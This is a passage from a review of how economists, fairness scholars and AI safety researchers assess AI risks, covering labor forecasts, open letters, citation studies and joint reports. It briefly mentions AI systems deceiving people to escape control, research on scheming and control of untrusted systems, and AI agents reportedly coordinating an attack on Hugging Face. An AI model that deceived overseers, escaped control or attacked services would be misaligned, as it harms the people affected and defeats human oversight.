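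However, the 58% participation rate in the overall forecast would be the lowest since the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. It is also 4.2 points below the CBO's projection. Each point represents about 2.76 million people, so the gap is nearly 12 million people.

Economists expect considerably lower participation than the CBO does, but most of this gap does not seem to be due to AI. Under rapid progress, participation falls by 7.6 points from its 2025 level. If AI causes half of that fall, other causes, such as an aging population, would lower participation by the other 3.8 points, to 58.8%. If those causes have the same effect whatever happens to AI, then AI lowers the overall forecast by only about 0.8 points, or roughly two million people.

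In explaining their growth forecasts, some economists pointed out that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of energy and chips to slow AI down, or expected trade wars and lower immigration to offset some of its benefits. A few mentioned extreme outcomes, including war, social collapse and existential risks from AI. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

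### Economists and AI experts

Economists in this survey expected modest effects even though they expected about as much AI progress as the AI experts did. Economists gave a combined probability of 61% to moderate or rapid progress, compared with 62% for the experts, 59% for the public and 55% for superforecasters. The groups also mostly agreed about the economy, with a median overall forecast of 2.5% growth in each. Forecasts varied much more within groups than between them.

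Karger and colleagues examined why people's forecasts differed using a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in forecasts by source. Two people can make different overall forecasts because they give the scenarios different probabilities or because they expect the same scenario to have different effects. The long-run forecasts differed mainly because people expected different effects from the same scenario. This result contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

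Disagreement about the effects of rapid AI progress can separate economists' forecasts more than disagreement about its probability. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect labor force participation of 58.5% without it. If one expects participation of 61% under rapid progress and the other expects 45.5%, their overall forecasts differ by about two points. If they instead both expected 55% under rapid progress but gave it probabilities of 14% and 50%, their forecasts would differ by only 1.3 points.

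Better evidence about AI's abilities would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement. Economists would also need to know how quickly firms adopt AI, what new work displaced people find and how governments respond. The survey covered fairly small groups, though. It also closed in February 2026, so economists might now put the probability of rapid progress above 14%.

### A change of tone in 2026

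The study appeared as economists were starting to talk about AI differently. The New York Times reported the change in April 2026, in an article the Oman Observer reprinted as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). Most economists still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the labor market, but they were beginning to take seriously the possibility that it soon could, and they worried that policymakers were not ready. The headline is stronger than the article, which calls the change "subtle".

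Some economists described changing their minds about AI well after ChatGPT's release in 2022, in response to newer systems. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago was skeptical when ChatGPT came out, because it made too many mistakes for most professional work. Imas reconsidered in late 2024, after OpenAI released a reasoning model, and began to think AI might matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution changed her mind more recently, after using AI agents that could do the basic research she usually hired students and recent graduates to do.

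Others were less impressed by demonstrations of what AI can do. Martha Gimbel, whose team found no unusual change in the mix of American occupations, pointed out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitized them. Gimbel thought economists should focus on how painful the transition would be. Imas agreed that speed matters, because gradual change would leave time for new jobs to appear.

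Short accounts of the research can make economists sound more alarmed than they are. Semafor introduced the study by Karger and colleagues by writing that economists predict "significant job losses, as AI takes off". That describes the scenario to which economists gave a 14% chance. Semafor's next lines partly explain this by attributing the effects to the fastest scenarios.

On 13 July 2026, economists published a short statement, "We Must Act Now". More than 200 people had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). Its organizers included Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Korinek had long taken extreme scenarios more seriously than most economists, and had announced plans to take leave from the university to join Anthropic.

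According to the statement, AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job displacement and opportunities such as much higher living standards. The statement therefore calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics of this AI and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it toward complementing people.

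People can sign the statement without expecting mass unemployment. It contains no forecast or probability, so an economist who gives rapid progress a 14% chance could accept every sentence. It also proposes no specific policies, so supporters and opponents of a job guarantee, for example, could both sign. The signatories, like the AI company staff who published *Pacing the Frontier* two weeks later, ask society to prepare for an outcome they consider possible.

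Acemoglu's signature is more informative because he had been among the leading skeptics of large productivity gains from AI. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu still calls much of the discussion of AI and productivity "brainless", but that recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption. These positions are compatible because if companies replace customer service staff with software that is only slightly cheaper, many people can lose their jobs while productivity hardly rises.

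The Wall Street Journal asked 16 prominent economists that summer whether AI would improve workers' lives or cost them their jobs. OODA Loop's *How 16 top economists think AI will change the job market* reproduces the newspaper's introduction, which also describes Americans as more anxious than excited about AI. Interviews with 16 well-known people can show the range of expert opinion, but not how common each view is.

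### How far expectations moved

The most direct evidence that expectations have changed is a July 2026 survey by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job-search company Indeed. The survey covered 120 economists and other labor market experts from universities, financial firms and research organizations. Of these, 61% said they saw at least somewhat more potential for AI to displace college-educated workers than they had a year earlier.

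Indeed asked people how their own views had changed, so differences between two samples cannot explain the result. But people often misremember what they used to think, and a year of news about AI and graduates may have led some respondents to overstate the change. Indeed also cannot check their memories against earlier answers, because this was the survey's first round.

For the whole economy, the same panel expected unemployment, on average, to rise only from 4.2% to about 4.4% by the end of 2026 and then stay there until mid-2027. When asked about AI's effect on employment over the next year, 52% expected at least a mild reduction, 35% a net gain and 13% no effect. Only 70 to 100 people answered several of the AI questions. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten points, so the 52% doesn't show that most labor economists expect a loss.

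Economists also disagreed about which workers would suffer. Software development ranked near the top of both the list of occupations likely to lose the most jobs to AI and the list of those likely to gain the most. Nearly everyone expected AI to raise productivity over three years, but only 4% thought the effect would be transformative.

Surveys of chief economists by the World Economic Forum also give a mixed picture. In May 2025, 47% expected AI to cause net job losses, according to Scoop's *Chief Economists Warn Global Growth Under Strain From Trade Policy Shocks* (2025). A year later, the World Economic Forum's *Global Economic Outlook Hangs in Balance between Geopolitical Headwinds and AI boost* (2026) reported that 92% expected greater adoption of AI over the following year. Yet in almost every industry, they expected meaningful productivity gains to arrive later than they had in January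 2026.

Two members of the Clark Center's European panel, Olivier Blanchard and Ricardo Reis, became more confident about growth. In the earlier growth poll, both were uncertain whether AI would have a substantial effect. When the Clark Center later asked about the next ten years, Blanchard thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, and Reis cited a range of 0.6 to 1.3 points. They remained cautious about jobs. Reis saw little evidence that higher productivity causes unemployment, while Blanchard wrote that "we really do not know, and history is not necessarily a guide this time".

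Economists' central forecasts for total employment therefore seem to have changed little, but many economists now see a greater risk of serious job losses, especially among graduates. Most of Indeed's respondents said their own assessment of the risk had risen, so a new willingness to plan for a bad case cannot fully explain the shift. That willingness probably explains much of the change in public statements, though. Planning for an unlikely disaster is reasonable if the losses would be large and the preparations are cheap or useful anyway.

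One such preparation is retraining. In the study by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% of economists supported a retraining program for people who leave jobs at high risk of automation. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected the program to raise labor force participation by one percentage point in 2030 and annual growth by 0.2 points, but they gave only a 10% chance that the government would introduce it. Far fewer economists supported broader policies for an economy with too little work. Only 13.7% favored a job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public, and 37.4% favored a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), compared with 47.9% of the public. Economists expected a basic income to lower participation by two points.

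A second round of the study would be the best test of whether expectations have changed, because economists could have come to see rapid progress as more likely without changing their overall forecast much. No second round is known as of December 2026.

### Job loss, inequality and market power

Economists also worry that AI will widen inequality and give a few companies too much power. No known survey compares how economists ranked these concerns against job loss before and after ChatGPT, but some evidence is relevant to the ranking.

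The third statement in the Clark Center's 2023 poll was that AI was likely to measurably increase income inequality. Chicago Booth Review's *How Will A.I. Change the Labor Market?* reported that Acemoglu agreed because he expected less educated, lower-paid workers to bear most of the burden. David Autor of MIT thought AI was slightly more likely to reduce inequality than to increase it. In 2026, the center replaced this statement with the one about unemployment. This change suggests that the organizers saw growing interest in job loss, but it does not show how the panelists would have ranked inequality and job loss.

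The panelists were more confident about AI's effects on pay than on unemployment, as Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) notes. Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley wrote that she was more certain that inequality would rise, through lower wages at the bottom, than that unemployment would rise. In Indeed's survey, 51% of respondents expected AI to widen the wage gap between high- and low-skill workers, and none expected the gap to narrow significantly. But 57% expected AI to put downward pressure on the wages of college graduates, compared with 34% for workers without degrees. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that these answers are consistent if AI raises the pay of a small group of technical specialists while holding down the pay of many other graduates.

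These surveys cover market concentration less, although economists have raised it. In comments on the Clark Center's *AI, Innovation and Society* poll, one European panelist called further concentration of monopoly power the biggest economic challenge from AI, because AI favors very large firms. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics instead said the most immediate challenges were AI's effects on labor markets and on political discourse, such as fake news. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* has also voted on whether antitrust investigations of the dominant AI firms would lower prices and promote competition.

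Job loss has become more prominent in economists' public statements, and "We Must Act Now" names large-scale displacement as its only specific risk. That is weak evidence that economists now rank job loss above inequality, partly because they do not treat the two as separate problems. If AI replaces workers, more of the nation's income goes to company owners and less to people who live on their wages. In the forecasts by Karger and colleagues for rapid AI progress, labor force participation is lower and the richest tenth of households hold a larger share of wealth.

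## Where the fields met: open letters, separate literatures and shared reports

Economists, fairness scholars and machine learning researchers mostly write for others in their own field. Since ChatGPT's release, some of them have also argued in public over which AI risks deserve attention, or worked together on reports and forecasts. These exchanges can show more directly than separate surveys whether the fields have moved closer together, because people from different fields respond to the same text or question.

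### Two statements in 2023

The first large dispute began less than four months after ChatGPT's release, with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They also asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs and eventually replace humanity, and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

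The letter does not mention bias or discrimination, but it cites work from all three fields to support its claim that AI poses profound risks. It cites "Stochastic Parrots", the list of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, books on superintelligence, and the study of occupational exposure by Eloundou and colleagues.

Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell objected to the letter within days. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." According to a summary on the website of DAIR, the research institute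 that Gebru founded, its *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it, and calls for regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

The two sides' proposals were compatible. A pause in training larger models would have left existing systems in use, including the hiring and lending software that fairness scholars study. Transparency rules would have covered those systems but would not have stopped a company from building one that nobody could control. The letter's signatories had also asked for audits and legal liability. The two sides disagreed mainly about which danger to prioritize, and whether to describe it as something powerful systems might do or something companies were already doing.

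On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), economists and ethicists also signed, but the release's list of notable signatories includes no economists or fairness scholars.

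The statement compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but not with discrimination or unemployment. Someone could therefore sign it and still believe that biased hiring software deserves more work today. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety also called it crucial to address the harms people already experience. Two years earlier, Hendrycks and his colleagues had avoided a full discussion of existential risk in a paper for academic readers. The statement's many prominent signatories now made the subject much easier for other researchers to raise.

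### The distraction argument

Critics of the two statements argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as leading politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from the harms that AI causes now. Critics add that talent, money and attention are limited, so people who already suffer from biased systems must wait while others work on speculative dangers.

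Some prominent people have ranked the risks this way. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". It also quotes Hinton, who considered the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Tegmark's point shows that extinction would be worse than biased software, but whether society should spend its next dollar on preventing extinction also depends on how likely it is and how much the money would reduce the chance.

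The usual reply is that people can care about both kinds of risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues this and adds that they should also care about the connections between the two. Whether attention to one reduces attention to the other depends on whose attention it is. A foundation with a fixed budget must turn down one project to fund another, and a legislature has time for only so many bills. But public interest in AI as a whole can grow, and a measure such as independent audits could help with both kinds of risk.

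### Tests of the distraction argument

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument on public opinion in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and then asked how much various risks concerned them. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophes without lowering concern about current harms.

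The experiments are good evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. But unlike participants, who can rate every risk as very concerning, funders and ministers have to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

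*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns had not decreased and had in some cases grown. This evidence weakens the argument but does not refute it, since attention to present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language research, and three, including FAccT, cover ethics. They defined AI ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, so the category is somewhat broader than fairness. They defined AI safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

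| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |

Safety research overtook ethics research in 2025. Its share of conference papers grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%, which is consistent with a response to ChatGPT and the public debate that followed. Ethics research also grew faster than the conferences as a whole, so the rise of safety research did not shrink it. The number of papers focused on race grew from 17 to 69 and remained between 5% and 7% of ethics research each year.

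The growth in safety papers is also weak evidence of growing concern about extinction, because a paper on how a model stores facts counts as safety research even if its writers never think about catastrophe. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers (1.3%) were about keeping control of untrusted systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

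Silva and Oduro are more concerned about what safety researchers leave out. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Eight of the safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities. These results are partly due to Silva and Oduro's decision to classify most work on social bias as ethics. To get around this problem, they also recorded the vocabulary of all 254 papers focused on race, and found that only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others showed that filters meant to remove toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this harm as an ethics problem, although a safety measure caused it.

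The distraction argument has more support in company policy. AI companies publish safety frameworks in which they commit to act if a model becomes too dangerous. Silva and Oduro point out that these frameworks focus mostly on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no equivalent threshold for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover it. As a result, evidence of racial bias usually cannot delay a model's release under these frameworks the way a dangerous result in a weapons test can. A company may still test for bias under other policies, and discrimination laws apply whatever its framework covers.

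### Who writes with whom

If the public arguments had brought safety and ethics researchers together, more of them should be working with colleagues from the other field. Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, selected those that contained any of 216 safety or ethics keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 remaining papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They labeled researchers the same way, based on their papers, and built a network of the 4,564 people who had at least two papers.

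Their main measure is homophily, the share of ties that connect people of the same kind. For safety researchers, it is

*H*<sub>safety</sub> = *w*<sub>safety</sub> / (*w*<sub>safety</sub> + *c*),

where *w*<sub>safety</sub> is the number of ties within safety and *c* the number of ties between the fields. The result was 73.5% for safety, 68.2% for ethics and 83.1% overall. The overall figure can be higher than both of the others because a tie between the fields counts against each field separately but only once in the total. For every 100 ties between the fields, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and

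(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%.

If people in the two fields had the same number of ties but chose their partners at random, only about half of the ties would be within a field. However, the method exaggerates the divide, because writing a paper together gives two people shared keywords and so makes them more likely to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels, but this does not correct the problem.

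Half of the researchers in the network (2,328 people) had keywords from both fields in their work. The three homophily figures are exactly consistent with each other if every tie is within safety, within ethics or between the two. This suggests that the calculation either left these researchers out or assigned each of them to one field.

Other results show a smaller gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs. Ethics researchers were therefore slightly more likely to be connected this closely to safety researchers than to one another. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of researchers lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure was 52.9% in the shuffled networks, so most of this concentration comes from the structure of the whole network,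 not from the divide between the fields.

Researchers can read and discuss work by people they never write with, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to measuring such reading and discussion. They added 1,780 safety papers to their FAccT and AIES papers and had a language model score each text for how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. Most of the rest mentioned it only in passing, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4% of all the papers as disengaged.

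The other 163 papers fell into three groups. In 72, researchers discussed both fields' concerns without examining how they relate; in 59, they tried to combine them; and in 32, they rejected the other field's approach. Rejection was over four times as common in ethics papers (1.5%) as in safety papers (0.3%). Researchers who tried to combine the fields often wrote about human values, for example by using a safety method for training models to investigate whose values a model should follow. None of their papers covered making models robust to attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

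These scores are approximate. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, their initial agreement was only moderate, and it improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. But a few errors would not change the main result. Many specialist papers are also bound to be narrow. A paper on fair lending, for example, may have no reason to discuss loss of control.

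Both network studies combine several years of papers in their main figures, so they show that the fields were separate but not whether the gap has narrowed since ChatGPT. They also leave out economics, and no known study has measured how often economists coauthor papers with researchers in AI safety or ethics.

### Shared reports

Joint reports require people from different fields to agree on a text. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in the UK. Bengio chairs it, and the first edition appeared in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on over 100 experts, including a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations. Daron Acemoglu, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers, as was Thomas Dietterich,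 who had declined to answer the AI Impacts survey. Atoosa Kasirzadeh was one of the writers, and the economists David Autor and Anton Korinek reviewed drafts.

The table lists the risks with their own sections in the 2026 edition, and topics from the 2025 edition that the new one leaves out.

| Category | Sections in 2026 | Topics dropped since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Criminal use of AI-generated content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | – |
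| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control | Bias |
| Systemic risks | Labor market effects; threats to human autonomy | Privacy; copyright; environmental harm; market concentration |

The first edition came close to combining the three fields' concerns in one list. Roytburg and Miller accuse its writers of largely neglecting bias and fairness, but it had a section on bias. Their criticism fits the 2026 edition better. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed its scope to risks arising from the most advanced systems, partly to complement the work of a new United Nations panel. They did not say that bias had become less serious. But a minister who reads only that edition will learn about loss of control and job losses and almost nothing about discrimination. This supports the claim that present harms can disappear from institutional agendas.

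Bengio and colleagues do not rank the risks or recommend policies. On loss of control, they report that some experts consider outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. They give no average probability. Instead, they separate three conditions that would all have to hold:

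- AI systems have the abilities needed to escape control, such as deceiving people and carrying out long plans.
- The systems tend to use these abilities against people's intentions, because someone instructs them to or because training gave them the wrong goals.
- People deploy the systems where they can do serious damage, for example with access to cloud computing or power grids.

This makes the disagreement easier to study, because skeptics can say which condition they doubt. It also lets people with very different estimates sign the same text. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require, partly because AI agents lost track of long tasks. Their evidence was published before December 2025, months before OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

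They treat the disagreement among economists in a similar way. Some economists expect little effect on total employment, while others expect large falls in wages and employment if AI outperforms people at nearly everything. The two groups differ mainly over whether AI will ever do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower purpose, which is to set out priorities for technical safety research. A planning committee of eight, most of them computer scientists, circulated a draft to more than 100 participants from 11 countries at a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The committee then revised it over several rounds and kept the points on which most people agreed. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, officials from several governments,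 and a few people known for work on algorithmic accountability, such as Rumman Chowdhury.

Song and colleagues group research topics into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and monitoring them after release. Assessing the risk of losing control has its own subsection. They list effects on labor, misinformation and privacy as things to measure through field tests and forecasts, but they exclude policy research and do not rank the risks.

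The consensus is mainly about which tools researchers should build, and people who fear different dangers can agree on that, since a researcher worried about extinction and one worried about discrimination both need reliable ways to test a model. Song and colleagues also looked for topics on which competitors gain by cooperating, and compared them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. This is a practical way to reach agreement, but it leaves out the fields' biggest disagreement, which is over which harms deserve resources first.

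### The same questions for different experts

Forecasting exercises can measure disagreement more precisely, because every group gives a number for the same event. The largest early one was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger and colleagues found that AI experts in the tournament thought human extinction from AI far more likely than superforecasters did. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

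Months of discussion barely moved the experts and superforecasters closer together. They disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war or pandemics. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity was 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters. The two groups still differed by a factor of about six after reading each other's best arguments, so unfamiliarity with the arguments is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

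Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems reached that level. Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. This is only a modest reason to give less weight to their low estimates of catastrophe, because someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that it will not kill everyone.

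In 2025, the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy specialists. In the early rounds, the institute found few systematic differences among these kinds of expert. Similarly, in the 2026 study of economists by Karger and colleagues, every group had the same median forecast for economic growth.

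That does not show the gaps have narrowed since 2022. The tournament compared AI experts with superforecasters on extinction, while the panel's early rounds mostly covered technical progress, adoption and economic effects over shorter periods. Experts who agree about when AI will do a given job may still disagree about whether it will escape control. Neither exercise treated fairness scholars as a separate group, so neither shows how their expectations compare with those of other groups.

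One of the panel's most quoted results is disputed. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But the question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this percentage is not the same as the scenario's probability.

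Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects everyone to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and nobody to choose it otherwise. She answers 23%. Another is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of his colleagues to exaggerate it and choose the rapid scenario. He also answers 23%, although he gives rapid progress no chance. The average answer therefore can't show how likely the experts think rapid progress is. It can still show whether their views have changed if the institute asks the same panelists again and their expectations about one another stay roughly the same.
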